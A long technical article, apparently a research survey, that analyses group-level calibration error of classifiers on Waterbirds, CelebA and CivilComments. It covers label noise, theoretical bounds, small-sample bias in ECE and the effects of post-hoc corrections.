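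The duplicate pairs give a rough estimate of the label noise. Two independent labels for the same face differ with probability 2Q(1−Q), so 112 conflicts in 5,068 pairs imply an average Q(1−Q) of about 1.1%. Across men and women together, 15.8% of the duplicate images have the blond tag, which makes the shortfall about 7 points. If the noise were also 1.1% among men alone, the shortfall on blond men would be 54 points. If the noise among men were a tenth of that, the shortfall would be about 5 points. A perfect classifier would therefore have some calibration error on blond men, but its size is unknown because Wu and colleagues do not report the conflicts separately for men.

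Plain labeling errors add to this, because they cause a classifier's confident, correct predictions of hair color to be counted as confident mistakes. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) used a vision-language model to check the labels of 3,839 CelebA images selected using a classifier's logits, and its output disagreed with the label for 1,679 of them. The examples printed in the paper include four clear mislabels and two people whose hair color is debatable.

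The reply is stronger for Waterbirds, where the bird's species determines the label and the bird is in the picture. However, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) mentions that this dataset, too, has some incorrect labels. The reply is probably weakest for CivilComments, because toxicity is a matter of judgement and a good classifier should be unsure about borderline comments. Part of any gap on toxic or non-toxic comments would therefore remain even if the classifier used every word.

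### What a low average loss guarantees

Calibration on attribute groups raises none of these difficulties, and ordinary training tends to produce it. Liu and colleagues prove this for a score f that estimates the probability of the positive class. They define the calibration gap of group a as the average distance, within the group, between the score and the actual rate of positive labels at that score. The excess risk is the expected loss L(f) minus L*, the loss of an ideal predictor that knows both the features and the attribute. For squared loss,

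$$\text{calibration gap of } a \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L^*}{\Pr[A = a]}}$$

The group's share is in the denominator because the loss is an average over everyone. Under squared loss, the excess risk is the mean squared distance between f and the ideal predictor. A group with share p that is off by δ contributes at least pδ² to it. An excess risk of ε therefore leaves room for an error of up to √(ε/p) in that group. (The theorem has an extra factor of 2 because it also covers a related measure, which compares the group's outcome rate at each score with everyone's.)

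For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the bound is 20 times the square root of the excess risk. An excess risk of 0.0001 limits this group's calibration gap to 20 points, compared with 2.8 points for a group that makes up half the population. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points for the 1% group requires an excess risk of about 0.000006. At an excess risk of 0.0025, the bound for the 1% group reaches 100 points and no longer limits the gap.

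Liu and colleagues also show that this dependence on group size is unavoidable in general. They construct problems in which the excess risk after training on n examples is at most of order 1/n, but the calibration gap is at least of order 1/√(pn), where p is the smallest group's share and pn is roughly the number of training examples from that group.

They name three conditions under which training for average loss is a good way to achieve group calibration. The class of models must be rich enough to come close to the ideal predictor, there must be enough training data, and the features must approximately reveal the attribute. The loss and the calibration gap must also be defined over the same population, so a low loss at the training proportions does not guarantee a small calibration gap at other proportions. In practice nobody can check the bound directly, because the ideal loss L* is unknown.

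A predictor can also be perfectly calibrated on each group and still have a large excess risk. For example, if the photograph determines hair color, the gender-only predictor is perfectly calibrated on men and on women but has an excess risk of 0.115.

Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set, but the theorem gives even less information about them than about an attribute group of that size. Applying it to them requires including the label in the attribute. The ideal predictor would then have the label as an input and incur no loss, so the excess risk would be the classifier's entire squared error, including any noise in the labels. If the photograph determines the label, L* is already zero, and including the label in the attribute doesn't change the excess risk.

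Liu and colleagues used logistic regression on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earns more than $50,000. The scores were close to calibrated by gender and race even when the model did not receive those attributes. As they added training data, the differences between groups in the outcome rate at a given score shrank, but the separation gap did not. Under their bound, some separation gap will persist however much data the model has, because the features do not determine income.

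### Any imperfect predictor has a bad group

Worst-group error also depends on which groups are evaluated. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) note in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that one can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect predictor is miscalibrated. The simplest is the set of examples it gets wrong. Such a group may be as complicated as the predictor itself, and calibration on it may require a perfect predictor. The paper's experiments use groups defined by available features that practitioners might consider important.

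The gender-only predictor's errors among men are exactly the blond men. Blond men are a more reasonable group than an arbitrary list of mistakes because their definition does not depend on the predictor. The same four groups apply to every classifier trained on CelebA, and a classifier that uses the hair can do well on all of them. Hansen and colleagues formally define a group as a subset of the possible inputs. Blond men are a group under that definition only to the extent that the photograph determines the hair color.

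### Attribute groups change with the proportions

Leaving the label out of the definition does not make a calibration figure independent of it, because the mixture of labels inside an attribute group can change. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds are 56 of the 3,554 photographs with a land background, or 1.6%. In the test set they are 642 of 2,897, or 22.2%. A classifier that has learned only the training rates for each background gets these gaps:

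| Photographs | Confidence | Gap at training proportions | Gap at test proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with land background | 98.4% | 0 | +20.6 |
| Landbirds on land | 98.4% | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Waterbirds on land | 98.4% | +98.4 | +98.4 |
| All with water background | 85.2% | 0 | +63.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 85.2% | +85.2 | +85.2 |
| Waterbirds on water | 85.2% | −14.8 | −14.8 |

The classifier is the same in the last two columns. The change is largest for water backgrounds, where waterbirds appear in 85.2% of the training photographs but only 22.2% of the test photographs, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds in the test set overall. The label-and-attribute gaps stay the same because changing the number of waterbirds on land does not change what those photographs look like.

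Of the four benchmarks that LaBonte and colleagues compare, only Waterbirds has such a shift. Attribute-group results from its test set therefore reflect both the classifier's errors and the effect of the rebalancing, while those from CelebA largely reflect the classifier's errors alone.

The change in proportions can also serve as a test for spurious correlations. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give the example of a classifier that assigns patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may rely on something that differs between the hospitals. They show that a score calibrated in several environments has no spurious correlation with respect to those environments, meaning that knowing the environment does not help predict the label once the score is known. It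 is harder to establish that this carries over to new environments. Their proof covers linear models with Gaussian data, and for classification it requires more than twice as many training environments as spurious features.

The two Waterbirds mixtures can serve as two environments. The background-only classifier fails the test because its 98.4% confidence is right in one mixture and 20.6 points too high in the other. A classifier that used only the bird could be nearly calibrated in both, because landbirds are 76.8% of the training photographs and 77.8% of the test photographs. A program that always answered "landbird" with 77% confidence could also be nearly calibrated in both, so Wald and colleagues combine the calibration requirement with one for accuracy.

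### Which definition suits which question

Suppose a classifier labels a new photograph "not blond" with 98% confidence. The user can often see that the photograph shows a man, but cannot tell whether it belongs to the group of blond men without already knowing the true label. The right group for judging how far to trust the reported confidence is therefore the attribute group, all men, with blond and non-blond men in the proportions that occur in use.

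Label-and-attribute groups are useful for finding how bad calibration could become if the group proportions changed. Sagawa and colleagues chose worst-group loss as their training objective because it equals the highest expected loss over every possible mixture of the groups. The same holds for ECE with fixed bins, since a mixture's ECE never exceeds that of its worst group. The extreme mixture, a population in which every man is blond, is unrealistic, but the classifier's error on it is an upper bound on its error on all the others. If the input determines the label, comparing the same groups also shows whether the classifier relies on the bird or on the background.

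A second reason to include the label is that the people harmed may share it. If a filter is confident that harmless comments mentioning Muslims are toxic, the people who wrote those comments are harmed, even if the filter is well calibrated across all comments that mention Muslims. Label noise makes it harder to tell how much better a filter could do, but this group still matters.

Grouping loss leads to wrong decisions about single cases only when the true probabilities within a score bin fall on both sides of the decision threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* shows that this is most likely when the calibrated probability is close to the threshold. For men in CelebA, the calibrated probability is 0.0203, so with a threshold of 0.5 the grouping loss can reach 0.0203 × (0.5 − 0.0203) = 0.0097 before any true probability has to exceed 0.5. If the photographs determine the hair color,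 the gender-only predictor's grouping loss is twice that, so some of its decisions must be wrong. At a calibrated probability of exactly 0.5, any grouping loss implies wrong decisions.

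## Measured gaps on CivilComments

Two studies fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and measured calibration error separately for comments that mention different identities. These attribute groups mix toxic and non-toxic comments. In both studies the worst group had a much larger ECE than the average, but the gap differs a lot between the studies, and part of the larger gap comes from small samples.

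### DistilBERT on 200,000 comments

Surana drew 200,000 comments from a pool of 1.8 million, 8% of them toxic, and split them into 160,000 for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. Training took two passes over the data. The ECE uses 15 equal-width bins, and the intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the test set, drawn with replacement.

The classifier had an error rate of 5.35% and an ECE of 0.013 on the full test set. On the 18,217 comments that mention no identity, which Surana calls the background, the ECE was 0.010.

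| Comments mentioning | Number | ECE | Gap to background | 95% interval of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 83 | 0.144 | +0.134 | 0.096 to 0.205 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.096 | +0.087 | 0.075 to 0.166 |
| Black | 146 | 0.095 | +0.085 | 0.077 to 0.180 |
| White | 276 | 0.087 | +0.077 | 0.064 to 0.144 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.071 | +0.061 | 0.053 to 0.111 |
| Male | 506 | 0.043 | +0.033 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
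| Christian | 474 | 0.042 | +0.032 | 0.025 to 0.060 |
| Female | 566 | 0.039 | +0.029 | 0.026 to 0.060 |

(Surana describes assigning each comment to the first identity it mentions. But the eight groups and the background add up to 20,644 comments, more than the test set holds, so some comments must count in more than one group.)

Temperature scaling did not change these figures, because the best temperature in Surana's search from 0.5 to 5.0 was 1.0. This is plausible, since about nine in ten comments are background, where confidence already matched accuracy closely. But the search also returned exactly 1.0 for two robustly trained models, one of which had ten times the overall ECE, so a coarse grid may also partly explain the result.

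### A larger test set and smaller gaps

Hansen and colleagues used the WILDS version of CivilComments, with 447,998 comments, and reshuffled it into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. They trained for ten epochs and measured ECE with ten equal-width bins, using the positive-class convention. Eight of their 13 overlapping groups consist of comments that mention men, women, LGBTQ people, Christians, Muslims, other religions, Black people or white people. The other five are complements such as "not Muslim". The smallest group, comments mentioning Black people, has 8,448 comments, roughly 1,700 of them in the test set.

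| Correction | Average ECE | Worst-group ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Platt scaling | 0.004 | 0.047 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Multicalibration, first algorithm | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| Multicalibration, second algorithm | 0.004 | 0.043 |

The multicalibration algorithms use each comment's group memberships to try to calibrate all groups at once. Isotonic regression uses only the score, yet it did at least as well here. It halved the worst-group error, which suggests that much of that error was common to all comments rather than specific to one identity. But it cut the average error by 90%, so the ratio of worst-group to average error rose from 3 to 16.

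Temperature scaling improved calibration for the worst group and slightly worsened it on average, the reverse of what pooled fitting would suggest. The selection procedure may explain this. Hansen and colleagues tried fixed temperatures from 0.2 to 4.0 alongside the fitted one and reported whichever did best on validation data. For the multicalibration algorithms, "best" meant the lowest worst-group error. If they applied the same criterion to temperature, they chose a value that favours the worst group and somewhat worsens the average, which fitting by log-likelihood would not do.

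The two studies differ in training length, data, bins and groups, so no single factor accounts for the difference between 0.065 and 0.144. But group size is an obvious possible cause, since the three smallest groups in Surana's table have the three largest errors.

### What a calibrated classifier would score on 83 comments

Suppose six comments fall in a bin with a confidence of 0.70. A calibrated classifier is expected to get 4.2 of them right, but the actual count is a whole number and differs from 4.2 by 0.91 on average. ECE uses the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so differences in either direction add to the total.

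*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) calls this folding, because taking the absolute value folds the negative estimates onto the positive ones. If the true error is zero and the estimate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its absolute value averages σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The paper shows the effect on a model that predicts deaths after a heart attack, using a measure closely related to ECE. The model's error was 0.0044 when measured on 32,000 patients. On samples of 500 patients, its error averaged 0.0130, and a perfectly calibrated model would have scored 0.0120.

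For a bin with n_m comments and confidence p_m, the accuracy of a calibrated classifier has a standard deviation of √(p_m(1 − p_m)/n_m). Weighting the bins by size gives an expected score of

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{noise} \approx \frac{0.8}{n}\sum_m \sqrt{n_m\,p_m(1-p_m)}$$

Applying this to the 83 comments that mention Jewish people requires the spread of the classifier's confidences, which Surana does not report. Its error rate on them was 11.6 points above the background rate, so its accuracy was about 84%. The invented spread below has an average confidence of 0.84 and uses eight bins, because only eight of 15 equal-width bins can hold a confidence of 0.5 or more.

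| Mean confidence | Comments | Expected miss (comments) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.517 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 0.567 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 0.633 | 6 | 0.95 |
| 0.700 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 0.767 | 7 | 0.93 |
| 0.833 | 9 | 0.93 |
| 0.900 | 13 | 0.88 |
| 0.970 | 33 | 0.72 |

The misses in the last column come from the exact binomial distribution because the normal approximation is rough for such small bins. They add up to 7.0 comments, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of 7.0/83 = 0.084, with a standard deviation of about 0.022.

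If Surana binned the probability of "toxic" instead, which the definition allows, all 15 bins can be occupied. A similar spread, with seven comments scattered over the bins on the toxic side, then gives 0.107. The measured 0.144 is 2.7 standard deviations above the average for a calibrated classifier with the earlier binning and 1.7 with this one. These figures somewhat overstate how unusual the measured gap is, because the group is the worst of eight, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has pushed up.

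Subtracting 0.084 from 0.144 would not give the real error, because folding matters less when the true error is large and fewer estimates land on the other side of zero. For example, in *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, mean ECE was 0.240 on samples of 500 sentences and 0.263 on samples of 50, a rise of only 0.023.

With the eight-bin spread, a true error of about 0.12 in every bin would produce an average score of 0.144, so noise would add less than 0.03. If the true error were all in the two most confident bins, noise in the other six would add about 0.065. A reasonable estimate is therefore that noise accounts for between a fifth and a half of the 0.144 under the predicted-label convention. The share could be larger under the other convention.

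### The other groups

The same formula gives an approximate ceiling that does not depend on how the confidences are spread. With K occupied bins and accuracy a, a calibrated classifier's expected ECE is at most about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{K\,a(1-a)}{n}}$$

This follows because the sum of K square roots is largest when all are equal, and the average of p(1 − p) cannot exceed a(1 − a) when the average confidence equals a. Surana reports each group's error rate relative to the background, and the background's own rate must be below the overall 5.35%, because every reported group has a higher one. Using 5.35% for it gives these ceilings:

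| Comments mentioning | Measured ECE | Ceiling with 8 bins | Ceiling with 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 0.144 | 0.093 | 0.127 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.096 | 0.082 | 0.112 |
| Black | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| White | 0.087 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Muslim | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.070 |
| Male | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| Christian | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| Female | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.037 |

All eight measured values exceed the eight-bin ceiling, and six exceed the 15-bin ceiling, four of them only barely. The ranking of the groups is much less certain, because measured ECE falls as group size increases, almost as fast as it would if it were pure noise. The table therefore cannot establish that the classifier is worse calibrated on comments about gay people than on comments about Muslims.

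The formula also depends on accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the same dependence for a version of ECE that uses squared distances, whose upward bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Comments mentioning white people have an error rate of about 25%, so they would show a larger ECE than background comments even in samples of equal size.

In simulations reported in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020), a test with fewer than 500 examples could detect only calibration errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000. The simulations used evenly spread confidences and squared distances. Six of Surana's eight groups have fewer than 500 comments, and only one of these six has a measured ECE above 0.10. The simulated thresholds are probably too strict for a toxicity classifier,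 whose confidences cluster near 1. Both CivilComments studies used bins of equal width, which Roelofs, Cain and colleagues found give more biased estimates than bins with equal numbers of examples.

A simple check would be to measure the background's calibration on equally small samples. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, a 2023 study of skin images, first found worse calibration for dark-skinned people on many metrics, but the differences disappeared when the larger group was cut to the size of the smaller one. On CivilComments, a sample of 83 background comments could have an ECE of up to about 0.05 from noise alone, five times the 0.010 that Surana measured on 18,217.

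### What the intervals leave out

Surana counts a gap as significant when its bootstrap interval excludes zero, and all eight intervals do. But zero is the wrong reference point, because even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated everywhere, the difference in size alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.08 between a group of 83 comments and a background 200 times larger.

The bootstrap does not remove this bias. Each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the test set, and the absolute value counts the combined error as positive in either direction. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that bootstrap intervals for such measures shift upwards and can never contain zero. The shift is visible in Surana's table, where the gap for comments mentioning Black people is 0.085, close to the bottom of its interval from 0.077 to 0.180.

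One common correction reflects the interval around the estimate, assuming that the resamples overshoot the estimate by as much as the estimate overshoots the true value. For comments mentioning Black people, this gives −0.010 to 0.093. The reflected interval for women also includes zero, the one for men just reaches zero, and the one for Jewish people runs from 0.063 to 0.172. When the true error is near zero, sampling noise adds 0.80σ to the average estimate but resampling adds only another 0.33σ, so reflection removes less than half of the bias.

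Hansen and colleagues give standard deviations over three random splits, such as 0.065 ± 0.005 for the worst group. These reflect differences between training runs but not sampling noise in the test set, which was the same each time. For a group of 1,700 comments with an error rate like the one Surana found for comments mentioning Black people, the noise ceiling with ten bins is about 0.025. The uncorrected 0.065 is well above that, but the 0.032 that remains after isotonic regression may be mostly noise, depending on which group it belongs to. The tables give only the maximum across groups, so they don't show which group that is.

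### Evidence from all identity comments together

Surana's own totals provide a better test than any single group. The background and the 1,783 comments that mention an identity do not overlap, so the overall ECE is at most the average of their two ECEs, weighted by size. With x for the ECE of the identity comments,

$$0.0133 \le 0.911 \times 0.0099 + 0.089\,x$$

which makes x at least 0.048. A calibrated classifier would score no more than about 0.03 on 1,783 comments, even with 15 occupied bins and an error rate of 25%. DistilBERT's calibration was therefore worse on comments that mention identities, and small samples cannot account for the whole difference. For a typical identity comment, a true error of around four or five points is more realistic than the 14 points of the worst group. This also brings Surana's results much closer to the uncorrected worst-group error of 6.5 points that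 Hansen and colleagues measured on larger groups.

### Overconfident, or too quick to predict toxicity

Surana describes the classifier as systematically overconfident on comments that mention identities. The ECE cannot support this, because it has no sign.

"Overconfident" can mean that a classifier overstates toxicity or that it overstates its confidence in the predicted class. Suppose a classifier biased by identity words gives a set of comments a toxicity score of 0.21, and 95% of them are harmless. It predicts "not toxic" with 79% confidence and is right 95% of the time, so it overstates toxicity but is underconfident in its prediction. Above a score of 0.5, the same bias makes the classifier overconfident in its prediction, because it predicts "toxic" and is right less often than its score implies. A single group can contain both underconfident and overconfident predictions.

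Some of Surana's other results do suggest overconfidence for comments mentioning white people, where many errors remained after low-confidence predictions were removed. A signed confidence gap for each group would show directly whether predictions are over- or underconfident, but neither study reports one.

Mean toxicity scores give a partial view of the label-and-attribute groups. They were 0.214 for harmless comments mentioning white people, 0.167 for those mentioning gay or lesbian people and 0.147 for those mentioning Muslims. None of these comments is toxic, so under the positive-class convention the means are also the three groups' ECEs. They are about twice the ECEs of the corresponding attribute groups. Some of this error is legitimate uncertainty about borderline comments, and without the mean for harmless background comments, it is unclear how much the identity words contribute.

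### Large language models as classifiers

Larger language models now do the same job without fine-tuning, by reading a comment and returning a label and a reason. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck, a collection of sentence templates with known labels, by changing only the group that a sentence mentions. All four agreed well with the labels overall, but changing the group reversed the decision on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.

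Every version of a hateful template is hateful, so each reversal includes at least one failure to recognise hate speech. Reversal rates measure accuracy and don't take confidence into account. The same rate could come from a model that reported 55% confidence on the sentences it got wrong, which could still be well calibrated, or from one that reported 99%, which would have a serious calibration problem. The rates show that identity words can still change a large model's decisions, but not whether its calibration differs by identity.

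### Shortcut words and average calibration

*The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) instead measures reliance on shortcuts directly and compares it with average ECE. Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned five language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text classification tasks. The tasks included hate speech detection on Twitter but not CivilComments.

They used a gradient-based method to find the three words that contributed most to each prediction, and counted the prediction as shortcut-based if those words were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. They then computed the share of shortcut-based predictions and a trade-off score, which is the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) divided by that share. They concluded that models with lower ECE tend to rely more on shortcuts.

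Bihani and Rayz's results support this only weakly. When the five models are compared within each task, more shortcut use goes with lower ECE on three of the eight tasks and with higher ECE on four. On the last task, news topics, all five models have an ECE of 0.01. Bihani and Rayz also name RoBERTa as a model that relies more on shortcuts and DeBERTa as one that relies less, but the shares averaged over the eight tasks are 80% for RoBERTa and 83% for DeBERTa. Part of the difference may come from the trade-off score, which depends on accuracy as well as on shortcuts. Accuracy also affects ECE, so the score and ECE can move together even if shortcut use stays the same.

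The definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include "awesome" in a positive film review, even though the word is a good reason to predict a positive label. The method cannot distinguish such words from spurious attributes like "Muslim" in CivilComments.

Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence about calibration within groups. The experiment does show that a classifier can rely heavily on shortcut words and still have a low average ECE, so a low average ECE is no evidence that a classifier avoids them. On news topics, between 92% and 97% of predictions counted as shortcut-based, and the ECE was 0.01.

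## Measured gaps on Waterbirds and CelebA

A search of preprints found no study that reports ECE for the four label-and-attribute groups of Waterbirds or CelebA, before or after temperature scaling. Published figures cover the average ECE of several classifiers on Waterbirds, ECE by attribute group on CelebA, and accuracy by label-and-attribute group on both datasets. Any confidence gap given for waterbirds on land or for blond men is therefore inferred from these figures.

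Large comparisons also report only average calibration. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and they call calibration error an essential metric. They list worst-case versions of accuracy, precision and F1 score, but only the ordinary pooled ECE for calibration.

### One network on two mixtures of groups

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, measured the ECE of the same network at two different group proportions. They split the Waterbirds training set into halves of 2,397 photographs with the same group shares and trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on one half for 300 epochs. The other half contains 92 landbirds on water and 28 waterbirds on land. (Their appendix swaps the words "land" and "water" when it names the groups, so it lists these 28 photographs as landbirds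 on water.)

At training proportions, the network had an accuracy of 96.8% and an ECE of 3.4%. On the balanced test set, it had an accuracy of 84.3% and an ECE of 15.1%. The 3.4% was almost certainly measured on the held-out half, because after 300 epochs a ResNet-50 would correctly classify nearly every photograph it was trained on. By the formula used above for CivilComments, sampling noise can account for at most about one percentage point of either ECE.

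In both cases the ECE is close to the error rate, which was 3.2% at training proportions and 15.7% on the test set. A network with 100% confidence on every photograph would have an ECE equal to its error rate. If the test-set ECE of 15.1 points is all overconfidence, the mean confidence there was 99.4%, which is plausible after such long training.

For comparison, the background-only classifier described earlier has an ECE of zero at training proportions. On the balanced test set, its accuracy is 50% and its mean confidence is 91.8%, so its ECE is 41.8%. The ResNet-50's increase of 11.7 points is a little over a quarter of that, which suggests that the ResNet-50 relies largely but not entirely on the bird.

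### Ensembles and other uncertainty methods

Choi and colleagues ran the same test on six other ways of producing a confidence score:

| Method | ECE at training proportions | ECE on balanced test set | Accuracy on balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 3.4% | 15.1% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 3.1% | 14.9% | 85.0% |
| Largest logit | 3.2% | 18.1% | 84.3% |
| Second classifier that predicts errors | 3.4% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
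| Fine-tuning on held-out data | 1.1% | 15.3% | 85.9% |
| Deep Gamblers | 1.3% | 17.3% | 85.1% |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.7% | 17.5% | 86.0% |

Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training both give the network a third output for abstaining. Deep Gamblers uses a loss modelled on horse-race betting, while self-adaptive training replaces the labels with a running average of the labels and the network's predictions.

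An ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, lowered the test ECE by only 0.2 points and took five times the computation. Averaging reduces errors that differ between networks, but all five networks learned from photographs with the same correlation between bird and background, so they probably share the errors it causes.

The ensemble did better on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to detect tumors. On images from hospitals not in the training data, its ECE was 21.1%, compared with 28.2% for a single network. Single networks varied much more between runs on this dataset, so there was more variation for averaging to remove. But the standard errors are over five points, so even this improvement is uncertain.

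Fine-tuning, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training all cut the ECE at training proportions to 1.3% or less. Self-adaptive training reached 0.7%, which a perfectly calibrated classifier could also score on 2,397 photographs because of noise. But all three methods did slightly worse than the plain softmax on the balanced test set. Someone choosing among them using held-out data from the training mixture would pick self-adaptive training, which has the second-highest ECE of the seven methods on the balanced test set.

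At least 3.5 points of self-adaptive training's 17.5% ECE must be underconfidence, because its test error rate is 14.0% and overconfidence alone cannot push the ECE above the error rate. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a bin's overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate. The abstention output may explain this underconfidence if it takes probability away from the two labels. The figure for the largest logit is hard to interpret, since a logit is not a probability.

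The paper reports its lowest test ECE, 13.9%, for its own method, which trains the network to be less confident on examples like those it gets wrong.

### Dividing the Waterbirds error between groups

On the balanced test set, at least one of the four label-and-attribute groups must have an ECE of 15.1% or more under the plain softmax, because pooled ECE never exceeds the weighted average of the group ECEs.

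The two accuracies allow a sharper estimate. The two minority groups together make up 5% of the training mixture and 50% of the test set. Landbirds account for about 77% of the minority photographs in the first case and 78% in the second, so the minority is nearly the same mix of birds in both. If the network's accuracy on each group is also the same, then with a_maj for accuracy on the two larger groups and a_min for accuracy on the two minority groups, in percent,

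$$0.95\,a_{maj} + 0.05\,a_{min} = 96.8, \qquad 0.5\,a_{maj} + 0.5\,a_{min} = 84.3$$

The solution is 98.2% for the larger groups and 70.4% for the minority groups.

Suppose that the whole test ECE of 15.1% is overconfidence. The larger groups and the minority groups each make up half of the test set, so their confidence gaps add up to 30.2 points. Overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate, so the larger groups, which have an error rate of 1.8%, contribute at most 1.8 points. The network would therefore be overconfident by at least 28.4 points on the minority photographs, and by at most 29.6, their error rate. On the worse of the two minority groups, it would be overconfident by at least as much as on the minority photographs overall.

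This estimate depends much more on the assumption about overconfidence than on the accuracies. Each point of underconfidence within the 15.1% would lower the bottom of the range by four points, while the sampling error in the 96.8% shifts the group accuracies by only about 0.4 points.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of the effect of temperature scaling. This estimate assumes that the network is equally confident in all groups and that scaling lowers its mean confidence to its accuracy on the validation set. If the validation data had the same group proportions as the training data, confidence would fall to 96.8%, and the network would still be overconfident by 26 points on the minority groups. The standard validation set is balanced, with 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water according to Le and colleagues. A temperature fitted on that set would lower confidence to 84.3%,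 leaving the network overconfident by 14 points on the minority groups and underconfident by 14 on the larger groups. A real network may be less confident on minority photographs before scaling, which would make both gaps smaller.

### CelebA by attribute group

For CelebA, Hansen and colleagues measured calibration directly, but only on 18 overlapping attribute groups. These were men, women, and people with tags such as "pale skin", "eyeglasses" or "wearing hat". They computed ECE with ten bins and the positive-class convention, as in their CivilComments experiments. They tested two networks, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

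| Network | Correction | Average ECE | Worst-group ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.8% | 2.8% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Temperature scaling | 1.7% | 4.6% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Platt scaling | 0.5% | 3.7% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Isotonic regression | 0.3% | 5.1% | 93.3% |
| ViT | None | 1.6% | 6.9% | 92.0% |
| ViT | Temperature scaling | 2.8% | 7.2% | 91.7% |
| ViT | Platt scaling | 0.9% | 4.7% | 92.4% |
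| ViT | Isotonic regression | 0.5% | 5.7% | 92.2% |

Without correction, the worst group's ECE is about four times the average for both networks. Part of this gap is noise. The smallest group, people with pale skin, has 8,701 images, about 1,740 of which should be in the test set. At 90% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated classifier could have an ECE of up to about 1.8% on that many images. This is a large part of the ResNet-50's 2.8% if pale skin is its worst group, but a small part of the ViT's 6.9%.

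Both networks have higher calibration error with temperature scaling, on average and for the worst group, but the corrected and uncorrected networks were trained separately. Temperature scaling cannot change a prediction, yet the ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 94.5% to 93.3%. This is probably because the corrected networks trained on fewer images, as Hansen and colleagues set aside 20% or 40% of the training data for the correction. The temperatures they tried also included 1.0, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Much of the increase in calibration error therefore probably comes from the weaker network.

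Comparing two corrected versions of the ResNet-50 avoids most of this problem because their accuracies are equal. Isotonic regression has less than a fifth of temperature scaling's average ECE, but it does not measurably improve worst-group ECE, which is 5.1% with isotonic regression and 4.6% with temperature scaling, a difference within the variation between runs.

Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, froze each classifier before correcting it, so their comparison does not have this flaw. They found that Platt scaling worked well on CelebA and that temperature scaling was less reliable in some configurations. They suggest that a single temperature may not be enough to correct errors in subgroups. Many of their configurations used incomplete labels, such as only positive and unlabeled images, so the result may not carry over fully to ordinary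 training.

### Why these figures reveal little about blond men

Only 2.1% of the men in CelebA are blond, so overconfidence of 50 points on them would add at most about one point to the ECE for all men. An attribute-group error of 2.8% is therefore compatible with almost any gap on blond men.

The multicalibration error that Futami and Ishida use would hide such a gap even if blond men were one of its groups. For a group c, a score bin w, a label Y and a predicted probability f(X), it is the largest value over all groups and bins of

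$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,c(X)\,w(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\,]\,\bigr|$$

where c and w are 1 for images inside the group and the bin and 0 otherwise. The average runs over all images, so a group's error counts in proportion to its size. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA, so they could contribute at most 0.009, even if the classifier gave every one of them a zero probability of being blond.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) tests a ViT on the same 18 attribute groups and also weights each combination of group and bin by its share of the images. Its code also records the worst unweighted error, but the main plot uses the weighted error.

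### Bounds from group accuracy

A group's accuracy A is enough to limit its confidence gap to between 0.5 − A and 1 − A. The lower bound, derived earlier, holds at every temperature. All the gaps in the next table are inferred from accuracies under standard training, and the last column assumes a mean confidence of 95% on the group.

| Group | Accuracy | Possible gap (points) | Gap at 95% confidence |
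|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (Sun and colleagues) | 40.3% | +9.7 to +59.7 | +54.7 |
| Worst CelebA group (*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023)) | 44.9% | +5.1 to +55.1 | +50.1 |
| Worst Waterbirds group (Sagawa and colleagues) | 60.0% | −10.0 to +40.0 | +35.0 |
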